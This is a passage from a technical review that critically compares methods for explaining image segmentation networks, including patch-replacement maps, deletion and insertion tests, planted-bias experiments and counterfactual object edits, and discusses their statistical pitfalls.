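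Jiang and colleagues also plot how the attribution score grows as they perturb more of the highest-ranked regions. PdCR's curve rises fastest, followed closely by MiSuRe's. This is better evidence than a sum of single effects, because PdCR could have done worse if its top-ranked regions had redundant effects. On these images, patches with large single effects evidently remain influential when other patches change too.

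The test still fits PdCR's purpose much better than MiSuRe's. MiSuRe looks for a region that is sufficient for the prediction, and removing such a region may not degrade the prediction if a second cue remains. An insertion test would suit MiSuRe better and might well reverse the ranking, because PdCR's ten patches cover only 640 of the 65,536 pixels and are placed where their individual effects are largest. A fair comparison would include both tests.

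Using a different fill from the one used to make the map would also make the deletion test more independent. If a map made with crops from other photographs still scores best when the test uses inpainting or plain skin, its ranking doesn't depend on the seams and false lesions that crops can introduce. If it scores best only when the test uses crops, it may mostly rank patches by how much the crops disrupt the network's output.

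In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing from the training images the pixels that a map ranks highest, retraining the network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The new network has seen images with missing parts, so their unnatural appearance no longer explains a fall in accuracy. But retraining twelve networks for three kinds of map on two datasets would take 72 training runs. Retraining also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, rather than which pixels the original network used. If a photograph contains two ink marks and the map correctly identifies the one that the original network used, the new network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy.

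### Gradients, interventions and a hybrid

Sakib and colleagues compared four kinds of map on everyday photographs from two standard collections, Pascal VOC and SBD. Two use gradients, one pooled and one element-wise, which correspond to Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM respectively. Region intervention divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid, hides one cell at a time and records how far the target score falls. The images are 224 pixels wide, so each cell is 16 by 16 pixels, and each map requires 196 altered images.

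The fourth method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), combines element-wise gradients *A*_g with region intervention *A*_r, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$A=\alpha A_g(1+\beta A_r)+(1-\alpha)A_r,\qquad \alpha=0.65,\ \beta=0.35.$$

A pixel with a gradient value of 0.8 and an intervention value of 0.5 scores 0.65 × 0.8 × 1.175 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.79. With the same gradient and no intervention effect, it scores 0.52. With the same intervention effect and no gradient, it scores 0.18. The formula gives extra weight to pixels that have both, but at these settings a pixel with a strong gradient and no measured effect still outranks one with a moderate effect and no gradient.

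The benchmark covers three pretrained networks in 17 runs, eleven on SBD and six on Pascal VOC. Two of the SBD runs used altered settings.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region intervention | best | 0.097 | 0.031 | below the hybrid |
| Hybrid (DEA) | second | 0.114 | 0.074 | between region intervention and element-wise gradients |
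| Element-wise gradients | below the hybrid | 0.226 | 0.060 | best |
| Pooled gradients | below the hybrid | 0.281 | 0.123 | below element-wise gradients |

Element-wise gradients are also the fastest. The hybrid beat them on deletion in all 17 runs, and it beat pooled gradients in all 15 runs that compared the two. These runs aren't fully independent, because the networks are pretrained and changing the random seed doesn't produce a new network. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no formal significance tests and describe their results as empirical trends.

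Region intervention's success on deletion is close to circular. The method hides parts of the image and measures the fall in mean class probability over the object, and the test does the same with the parts that the map ranks highest. The two differ mainly in that the method hides one cell at a time and the test hides a fifth of the object at once. DEA contains the region intervention map, so it inherits some of this advantage, and its improvement over gradients on deletion was to be expected. (The CT study with organs and supervoxels had a related problem, because its regular blocks did well by containing the target itself.)

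The insertion results are more surprising, with region intervention last on both collections and pooled gradients first. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion favours broad maps, and decline to rank methods by it. Yet the test restores the same share of the object's pixels for every map, so breadth can help only by changing which pixels are restored. A smooth map probably restores one connected piece of the object, whereas a more detailed map may restore scattered fragments unlike anything the network has seen. This is a reasonable objection to insertion, but it also applies to deletion, because hiding scattered fragments produces strange images too. Without insertion, the main measure of faithfulness is deletion, which is the test that most resembles one of the four methods.

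Region intervention also has the smallest off-target drop (ODD), which seems surprising. It ranks background cells by how far the score falls when they are hidden, so hiding the top-ranked cells should produce a large drop. The formula may explain this. ODD can't exceed 1, because a score can't fall below zero, but it has no lower limit. Suppose the network almost misses an object and gives it a mean probability of 0.02. If hiding a distracting piece of background raises this to 0.10, ODD is (0.02 − 0.10) / 0.02 = −4.

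For element-wise gradients on Pascal VOC, the average absolute drop is 0.982. Sakib and colleagues trace this to DeepLabV3, which has a value of about 2.565 in both of its runs. An average above 1 is possible only if hiding the background more than doubled the score for some images. Region intervention avoids ranking such distracting cells highly, because hiding them raises the score. It may therefore do well on the off-target test by avoiding large rises, even if it correctly identifies context that the network needs. Reporting rises and falls separately, or using the plain difference in probability, would show whether this explains its result.

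### Planting the answer in the training data

A more independent test needs images in which the researcher knows what the network uses. Hoyer and colleagues created such images to test grid saliency, their method for finding the smallest context that preserves a prediction. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background with a second texture in the upper half and a third in the lower half. The network must outline and identify the digit.

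1. Choose a digit, such as 2, and a background texture.
2. Generate 50,000 training images in which this texture always accompanies the digit, in either the upper or the lower half.
3. In the strongly biased version, never show the texture with any other digit. In the weakly biased version, let it appear with other digits too.
4. Train a network on these images.
5. Test it on images in which every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit.
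6. Make a heatmap for the chosen digit in new biased images and measure whether it highlights the half with the planted texture.

Hoyer and colleagues repeated the experiment for 50 combinations of digit and texture. In step 5, the networks outlined the chosen digit less accurately than networks trained without a bias, and the drop in accuracy was larger when the training bias was strong. This confirms, without relying on any heatmap, that the networks had learned to use the texture.

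To measure localisation, they divide the brightness of the map on the half with the planted texture by its brightness on the whole background:

$$\mathrm{CBL}=\frac{\|C_{\text{bias}}\odot M\|_1}{\|C\odot M\|_1}.$$

Here *M* is the heatmap, *C* marks everything outside the digit, and *C*_bias marks the half of that area with the planted texture. If a map has 5.5 units of brightness in that half and 0.5 in the other, CBL is 5.5 / 6, or 0.92. A map unaffected by the texture would score about 0.5.

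Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both strengths of bias. The three gradient methods in the comparison scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. They were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), and a form of integrated gradients. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were very sensitive to the type of texture, and for some textures they highlighted the wrong half. Grid saliency also did well on two other network backbones.

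A separate measure, the map's average brightness over the background, was meant to detect whether a bias exists. Integrated gradients did about as well as grid saliency for the biased digits, but their maps were also bright for unbiased ones. A user would have to decide how bright a map must be to indicate bias, which is hard when the bias is weak.

This comparison seems fair in most respects. Grid saliency produces a map of 4 by 4 cells, and Hoyer and colleagues smoothed the gradient maps to the same resolution. They chose the optimiser's settings partly by looking at a few maps, but a wide range of settings gave similar results. But their version of integrated gradients leaves out the usual multiplication by each pixel's difference from the baseline and discards the sign, so the full method might have done better. They didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

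The planted answer doesn't depend on removing anything, so grid saliency can't score best merely because the test repeats the method's own operation. Of the studies in this section, this one gives the strongest reason to trust a method based on altering the image, but only for large cues. A map passes by identifying the correct half of a small picture, which is much easier than finding a ruler or a single hair in a skin photograph.

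Grid saliency's success with the planted texture does not show that PdCR would also succeed. The texture fills up to 32 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and PdCR would replace one and leave up to 31 visible. If the remaining texture is enough to preserve the network's prediction, PdCR could miss the bias entirely. Grid saliency should find it, because its optimiser adjusts the whole background at once and has to keep enough of the texture visible to preserve the prediction.

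PdCR could do better than grid saliency on another part of the experiment. When Hoyer and colleagues paired a texture with the digit 9, networks also became worse at outlining a 4 in the unbiased images, probably because the texture counted as evidence against a 4. Grid saliency can't detect this effect because it finds only context that supports a prediction. PdCR's signed effects could reveal it, if replacing a single patch changes the output.

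Jiang and colleagues mention these synthetic images but object that such biases remain hard to measure in practice. That is true of accidental biases, but researchers can also add a bias to medical photographs deliberately. For example, they could paste a coloured dot beside every lesion above a certain size in the training set, train a network, and confirm that moving the dot to small lesions changes the outlines the network draws. A good map should then highlight the dot. Using one dot in some training sets and two identical dots in others would show how much accuracy is lost by testing patches one at a time when the evidence is redundant.

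### Handwriting and street scenes

Brini and colleagues applied six explanation methods to two collections of medieval manuscripts, CB55 and UTP-110, and to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Two of the methods, RISE and MiSuRe, alter the image. The other four work backwards through the network: a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM, gradient times input, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which distribute the output score among the pixels layer by layer. The researchers explained the segmentation of main text in the manuscripts and of cars in the street photographs.

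They judged RISE a failure on the manuscripts and found MiSuRe's maps too general there, while both methods gave sensible maps for the street scenes. Their new measure, the Attribution Concordance Score (ACS), works like an overlap score. Its precision is the share of the map's positive values that fall on the annotated class, and its recall falls when the map has negative values there. ACS is the harmonic mean of the two:

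| Method | CB55, text | UTP-110, text | Cityscapes, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.793 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.630 | 0.832 | 0.627 |
| Gradient times input | 0.391 | 0.588 | 0.748 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.647 | 0.678 |
| MiSuRe | 0.544 | 0.601 | 0.910 |
| RISE | 0.181 | 0.249 | 0.721 |

RISE's drop is large. On a page that is 10% text, a map that is equally bright everywhere would have a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1 and an ACS of 0.18. If text covers at least a tenth of the CB55 pages, RISE did no better there than such a map. MiSuRe's results are less clear, since it ranks third of six on CB55 but first on Cityscapes. LRP, which doesn't alter the image, has the lowest score in the table.

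RISE may fail on the manuscripts because it hides blocks of an image, and a block of a manuscript page usually contains both ink and parchment, so the method can't separate their effects. In the street scenes, a car is large enough to fill whole blocks. However, Brini and colleagues also used different patch sizes, 32 by 32 for the manuscripts and 8 by 8 for the street scenes, so the type of image may not be the only cause. They used 500 random masks per image, a quarter of the number in Hasany and colleagues' comparison with MiSuRe.

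The amount of data in this comparison is uncertain too. The pointing game, another of the measures used, scores a map 1 if its brightest pixel lies on the annotated class and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over the images. All 18 published averages are exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each row comes from a single image.

A more basic problem is that ACS doesn't measure influence on the network. It rewards maps for resembling the annotation, so a method that returned the network's own mask would score very well. In Brini and colleagues' results, the overlap scores tend to be best at the last layer, where the formula shows that Grad-CAM does little more than copy the logits. The experts who rated the maps also preferred this layer, but they were following instructions to give high marks to maps that coloured the pixels of the class. If the network used the page margin to locate the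 text, a map that correctly highlighted the margin would lose marks in both the overlap scores and the experts' ratings.

They did run one test of influence, called infidelity, on the four methods that work backwards but not on RISE or MiSuRe. It hides parts of the image and compares the real change in the output with the change that the map predicts:

$$\mathrm{Infid}=\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta^\top\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big],$$

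where φ is the map and δ is the content that the test removes. The test checks the size of the effects as well as their order, which deletion doesn't. But it can reward a map for having small values. A blank map predicts no change, and this is nearly correct whenever the network barely reacts. In a trial with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that Brini and colleagues chose for this test, the network's average confidence fell by only 0.0002. Comparing each map's error with that of a blank map would reveal whether it predicts anything.

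In Sakib and colleagues' benchmark, region intervention was also weak on thin structures, which a fixed grid sometimes missed. A coarse grid could also fail on retinal vessels, which are thin and spread across the whole image, much like handwriting. PdCR's small patches and target areas should help, since changing a short piece of vessel can noticeably affect Dice in a 32 by 32 pixel square. Planting a cue in retinal photographs would test this directly.

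## What the effects show about segmentation networks

Jiang and colleagues used PdCR to compare how much of an image each of their twelve networks responds to. For each network and dataset, they report the average shares of supportive, misleading and irrelevant patches. On skin lesions, about 71% of patches were irrelevant to U-Net but 35% to TransUNet, which adds attention to a convolutional network. Misleading patches appear to be about as common as supportive ones.

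### Context use in twelve networks

Convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, so information travels across the image gradually. Attention lets each location use information from distant ones directly, although Swin-Unet restricts this to windows. Mamba layers process the image as a sequence, updating a running summary as they go. UNeXt adds multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, and U-KAN adds layers that learn their own response curves. Each cell below gives the percentages of supportive, misleading and irrelevant patches, in that order.

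| Network | Mechanism | Skin lesions | Retinal vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Convolution | 14.5 / 14.8 / 70.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 / 83.9 |
| SegNet | Convolution | 17.3 / 19.3 / 63.5 | 13.7 / 16.0 / 70.2 |
| UNet++ | Convolution | 19.4 / 24.4 / 56.2 | 16.2 / 11.6 / 72.2 |
| HRNet | Convolution | 24.5 / 25.3 / 50.2 | 15.4 / 18.4 / 66.3 |
| SegFormer | Attention | 26.1 / 29.9 / 43.9 | 20.8 / 25.7 / 53.4 |
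| TransUNet | Attention, convolution | 27.9 / 36.7 / 35.4 | 30.6 / 34.1 / 35.3 |
| Swin-Unet | Attention in windows | 14.1 / 11.9 / 74.1 | 3.0 / 2.3 / 94.8 |
| UNeXt | MLP, convolution | 36.0 / 32.6 / 31.5 | 37.1 / 29.3 / 33.6 |
| VM-UNet | Mamba | 30.5 / 29.0 / 40.5 | 28.8 / 25.7 / 45.5 |
| LightM-UNet | Mamba | 29.2 / 30.8 / 40.0 | 24.5 / 21.9 / 53.6 |
| U-KAN | Learned curves, convolution | 30.2 / 24.8 / 40.9 | 41.0 / 28.7 / 30.4 |
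| MCU-RE | Mamba, convolution | 35.5 / 29.2 / 35.3 | 7.3 / 5.4 / 87.3 |

U-KAN's three published figures for skin lesions add up to 96% instead of 100%. Changing one digit in any of them would correct the total, so readers can't tell which one is wrong. The error is too small to affect the comparison with other networks.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the patterns in the maps to the networks' designs. The early convolutional networks rely mostly on nearby patches, while UNet++ and HRNet, which combine several scales, respond to more of the image. Swin-Unet's maps have a block-like pattern, as expected from its window-based attention, while those of SegFormer and TransUNet are more continuous. In VM-UNet's maps, the influential patches tend to follow the rows and columns near the target area, and in LightM-UNet's they run mostly horizontally.

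These explanations are plausible, but a network's mechanism is a poor guide to how much context it uses. UNeXt has no attention, yet it responds to more of the skin images than any of the three networks that have it. The stripes in the Mamba maps could also come from the images, because the retinal vessels run mostly horizontally. Rotating a retinal photograph by 90 degrees before computing its map would help distinguish the two causes, because only stripes caused by the vessels should turn with the photograph.

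### From skin to vessels

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the same network can change its strategy between datasets. In their main example, MCU-RE, about 65% of patches influence the network on skin lesions but only 13% do on vessels, where its maps resemble those of a convolutional network. But TransUNet's share of influential patches is about 65% on both datasets, UNeXt's falls by only two percentage points, and U-KAN's rises.

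"The same network" here means the same architecture with separately trained weights for each dataset. The published figures have one row per architecture and dataset and don't include the variation between images or training runs. If a second MCU-RE trained on the same vessels had 40% influential patches, the change of strategy would look much less striking.

Dice also differs in sensitivity between the datasets. Suppose a target area contains 100 vessel pixels and the network marks 100, of which 80 are correct. Losing one correct pixel lowers Dice by about 0.6 points. In a square almost filled by a lesion, with 1,000 pixels in each mask and 950 correct, losing one correct pixel lowers Dice by about 0.05 points. A fixed threshold should therefore make more patches look influential for vessels, but the average share of influential patches is lower for vessels (39%) than for lesions (51%).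 This supports Jiang and colleagues' view that networks rely on more local information for vessels.

However, the lesions have blurred borders, so many of their pixels may have probabilities close to one half. A very small disturbance can move such a pixel from one class to the other. The share of influential patches therefore reflects these borderline probabilities as well as the network's use of context. A network could respond to half the image without getting much useful information from it.

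### Misleading patches

Averaged over the twelve networks, 25.4% of patches are supportive and 25.7% are misleading on skin lesions, compared with 20.6% and 18.9% on vessels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that deceptive patterns are more pervasive in segmentation than people commonly recognise. If they are right, about a quarter of a typical skin photograph makes the network's outline worse.

Some patches almost certainly mislead the networks. In skin maps, replacing the most misleading patch raises Dice by 3.1 points on average, while replacing the most supportive one lowers it by 3.4. The strongest effects are much less balanced on vessels, with a rise of 2.1 points and a fall of 5.5, and the supportive effect is larger for all twelve networks. The claim that misleading and supportive patches are equally common therefore depends mainly on the many weak effects, because counting patches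 gives an effect of 0.03 points the same weight as one of 3 points.

Sampling error, which can exceed the 0.02-point boundary between irrelevant and influential patches, would also split weak effects about evenly. The published shares allow a rough check. U-Net has about 14,800 influential patches across the 50 skin images. If chance decided each sign independently with even odds, the shares of supportive and misleading patches would typically differ by 0.24 percentage points, and the actual difference is 0.23. For TransUNet, the same calculation gives a typical difference of 0.36 points, but the actual difference is 8.8.

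Chance could therefore explain U-Net's balance but not TransUNet's surplus of misleading patches, if every patch gets its own random fills. If the software uses the same 50 fills for all patches in an image, the errors for different patches are correlated, and chance can produce larger differences.

A third possibility is that the effects are real but their signs mean little. Suppose a network draws a lesion's border one pixel too far out in one target area and one pixel too far in at another. A distant patch makes the network slightly more likely to label pixels as lesion, so replacing the patch shrinks the outline everywhere. Dice rises in the first area and falls in the second, so the patch counts as misleading for one and supportive for the other, although it affects the network in the same way in both. If borders are too wide about as often as they are too narrow, about half of all such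 patches will count as misleading without containing anything deceptive. If the border is blurred, the sign may even depend on where the annotator drew it.

CEM's super-resolution results fit both this explanation and sampling error. SRCNN, a small early network, has 3.1% supportive and 0.1% misleading patches, while HAT, a large transformer, has 27.8% and 24.6%. The share of influential patches rises from 3% to 52%, but supportive patches exceed misleading ones by about 3 percentage points in both networks. This surplus is between 2.9 and 4.5 points for eight of the twelve super-resolution networks. Networks that respond to more of the image mostly seem to add supportive and misleading patches in equal numbers, as expected if the signs of the additional effects were close to random.

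Hu and colleagues instead take these figures as evidence that using more of an image exposes a network to more misleading content. Their denoising results give this view some support by showing that the procedure doesn't automatically split patches evenly between supportive and misleading. For the denoiser DnCNN, 5.8% of patches are supportive and only 0.08% are misleading.

### Does the sign repeat?

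Jiang and colleagues could test for sampling error with the runs they already have. They would use 25 of the 50 fills to select influential patches and the other 25 to check whether each selected patch's effect keeps its sign. The selection must not use the second half, because choosing patches by their average over all 50 fills would favour those on which the halves agree.

A patch with no average effect keeps its sign about half of the time, and a patch with a strong effect nearly always does. If a share *f* of the selected patches have strong effects and the rest have none, the expected share that keep their sign is

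$$A=f+\frac{1-f}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=2A-1.$$

If 80% of patches keep their sign, about 60% have real effects. This estimate is somewhat too low if many real effects are weak, because weak effects sometimes change sign too. The calculation should treat supportive and misleading patches separately. If 95% of the supportive patches kept their sign but only 55% of the misleading ones did, most of the apparently misleading effects would be noise.

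Confidence intervals would serve a similar purpose, although they too would wrongly mark some patches that have no effect. A second set of fills from a different source is a stricter test, because it also reveals effects whose sign depends on the kind of fill. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of models that describe pictures in words, applied a similar test to whole objects by removing the same ones again with an inpainting network of a different design, which produced 1,306 new edited scenes. The main difference between humans and models remained statistically significant, which supports the overall finding but doesn't show that each object kept its effect.

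None of these tests can rule out the third possibility, because a real shift of the border will keep its sign when the fill changes. Ruling it out would require recording whether each intervention enlarges or shrinks the predicted mask, and comparing the signs across several target areas. Neither step needs new runs if the software stores the masks. A patch is hardly a distraction if intervening on it shrinks the mask everywhere and the patch is misleading only where the outline was too wide. It is more plausibly a distraction if the intervention raises Dice in most of the areas it affects.

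### The one-pixel experiment

Hu and colleagues gained 5.13 dB by recolouring one pixel in RCAN's most misleading patch. This isn't direct evidence that such patches harm the output, because they optimised the colour to bring the output closer to the correct image. A new colour could do that without correcting anything wrong with the original pixel.

Replacing the whole patch with ordinary content improves the output by only 3.43 dB on average. Changing the single pixel improved it by 1.7 dB more than that, so the new pixel value was probably steering the output rather than just no longer misleading the network. According to a caption, the pixel also ended up black, a colour that Hu and colleagues reject as a fill.

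The experiment shows that RCAN's output can depend heavily on one distant pixel. It gives little evidence of how common misleading patches are, and it gives no practical way to correct the output, since a user who already had the correct image wouldn't need the network. A fairer test for segmentation would be to pick the most misleading patches using one set of fills, replace them all at once with new fills, and only then consult the annotation. Dice should rise if the patches mislead the network, but it would be about as likely to fall if the signs of their effects were mostly noise.

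### Removing whole objects

Cars and trees are easier to interpret than 8-by-8-pixel patches. Unlike patch positions, they also let researchers combine results from many images.

Shetty and colleagues removed objects from photographs by inpainting. Removing a car noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases. They consider the effect of removing the plant harmless, since a pot without a plant looks like a trash can, but they call the dependence on cars undesirable because a self-driving vehicle must recognise an empty road.

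Most removals affected only a few specific classes. Shetty and colleagues argue that the inpainting can't be the cause of these effects, because flaws in it would have disturbed every class. This is a good argument against a general reaction to edited images, but it is weaker for cars and roads, because the hole left by a car usually lies on or next to the road, where any flaws could affect the road's outline.

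Better evidence comes from retraining. Shetty and colleagues trained the network again with objects removed from some of the training images, so that it had to label the rest without them. They then tested both networks on ordinary photographs, using IoU, the overlap measure related to Dice:

| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Road affected by its most influential object | 21% of cases | 9% |
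| Sidewalk affected by its most influential object | 22% of cases | 14% |
| Road, 258 photographs with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Road, 149 photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk, photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sidewalk, photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The photographs in the last four rows contain no inpainting, and the improvement appears only where there are no cars, as expected if the original network relied on cars and the retrained one relied on them less. The removals thus predicted a weakness that also appeared in unedited images, and training against that weakness reduced it. Neither PdCR's misleading patches nor the one-pixel experiment has comparable support.

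The result depended on which objects were removed. When Shetty and colleagues picked them uniformly at random, the average IoU over all classes fell from 0.377 to 0.320. They attribute the drop to large objects, such as beds and mountains, that the inpainting network couldn't replace convincingly. The version in the table more often removed objects that were easy for the network, and its average rose to 0.385.

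These percentages ignore the direction of each change. Recording it would require no new runs and would show whether misleading objects are as common as PdCR's misleading patches. A result of 20% supportive and 2% misleading, for example, would suggest that PdCR's even split between supportive and misleading patches comes from the patches' small size.

Researchers still use this design. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses photorealistic inpainting to remove each detected object in turn from driving scenes, to find out which objects influence models that drive a car.

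### Replacing the object the user asks for

Some recent segmentation models take a text query, such as "the blue bus", and outline whatever matches it. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models still outline something when the queried object is no longer there. Its benchmark, HalluSegBench, contains 3,673 pairs of images covering 816 kinds of object. In each pair, an image generator has replaced one object with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, while the rest of the scene is meant to stay the same.

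Each pair gives four tests, because the experimenter can ask for the bus or the taxi in either image. The model should outline the object when it is present and return an empty mask when it isn't. To measure the mistakes, Li and colleagues use a confusion score:

$$\mathrm{CMS}=\frac{\alpha|C|+|N|}{\alpha|M|}.$$

*M* is the object actually in the image, *C* is the part of the wrong mask that covers it, and *N* is the rest of that mask. With α set to 3, covering the wrong object counts three times as much as marking other pixels. If the taxi has 1,000 pixels and a model asked to segment the bus marks 600 of them plus 300 others, the score is (1,800 + 300) / 3,000 = 0.70. An empty mask scores 0.

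For queries that name an object directly, five of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | Original image, query changed | Image changed, original query |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Changing the image causes more confusion than changing the words for eight of the nine models, and for all nine on queries that require reasoning, such as "item used for watering plants". Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on context instead of visual evidence.

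The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model that labels the taxi as a bus may be relying on the surrounding street, or the taxi may look enough like a bus to be mislabeled. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the benchmark deliberately uses similar replacements. Removing the bus and leaving an empty street would help separate these explanations, since any bus-shaped mask would then have to come from the surroundings. The two columns also differ in that only the second involves generated images.

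Li and colleagues trained their model, RobustSeg, on image pairs from a separate part of the benchmark. Its score is about 46% lower than SESAME's when the query changes, but only 6% lower when the image changes. Rejecting a wrong word seems easier to learn than detecting a replaced object.

The supplement to *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* gives the confidence intervals that PdCR's tables lack. It measures, among other things, the drop in IoU from the correct test to a mismatched one, where a larger drop is better. The average drop is 0.417 ± 0.007 when the query changes and 0.398 ± 0.007 when the image does. The width of the intervals suggests that they were calculated as if nine models' answers to the same image pair were independent. If the answers are strongly correlated, the true intervals could be up to three times as wide, and the small difference between the two drops would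 be less certain. The supplement also reports results by object size. For LISA-7B, the confusion score with a changed image is 0.99 for small objects and 0.60 for large ones.

### Changing only the surroundings

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to PdCR's question because some of its edits change an object's surroundings but not its identity. For example, given a picture of a teddy bear in the snow, a model should outline the bear for the query "teddy bear" and reject the query "polar bear". Human reviewers kept only 4.4% of the generated edits, leaving 2,146 test cases, 593 of them with new surroundings.

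SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, wrongly accepted 7.9% of the misleading queries when the edit changed an object's surroundings, and 66.3% when it changed the object's material but kept its shape. One example of a material change is an airplane made of cloud, paired with the query "real airplane". In the new surroundings, the model's outlines for the correct queries remained reasonably good, with a mask-matching score of 71.7 out of 100. Jiang and colleagues had warned that disrupting all of an image's context makes a model behave abnormally, but a coherent new background evidently doesn't always have that effect.

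Other models did much worse. YOLO-World accepted 70.5% of the misleading queries in new surroundings and Grounded SAM 2 accepted 98.1%. These rates describe only the edited images, so they are not causal effects. The effect of the snow is the difference between how often a model accepts "polar bear" for the teddy bear in the snow and how often it does so for the same bear in the original photograph. Grounded SAM 2 also accepted over 90% of the misleading queries after the other kinds of edit, so it may accept almost any query that roughly fits the object.
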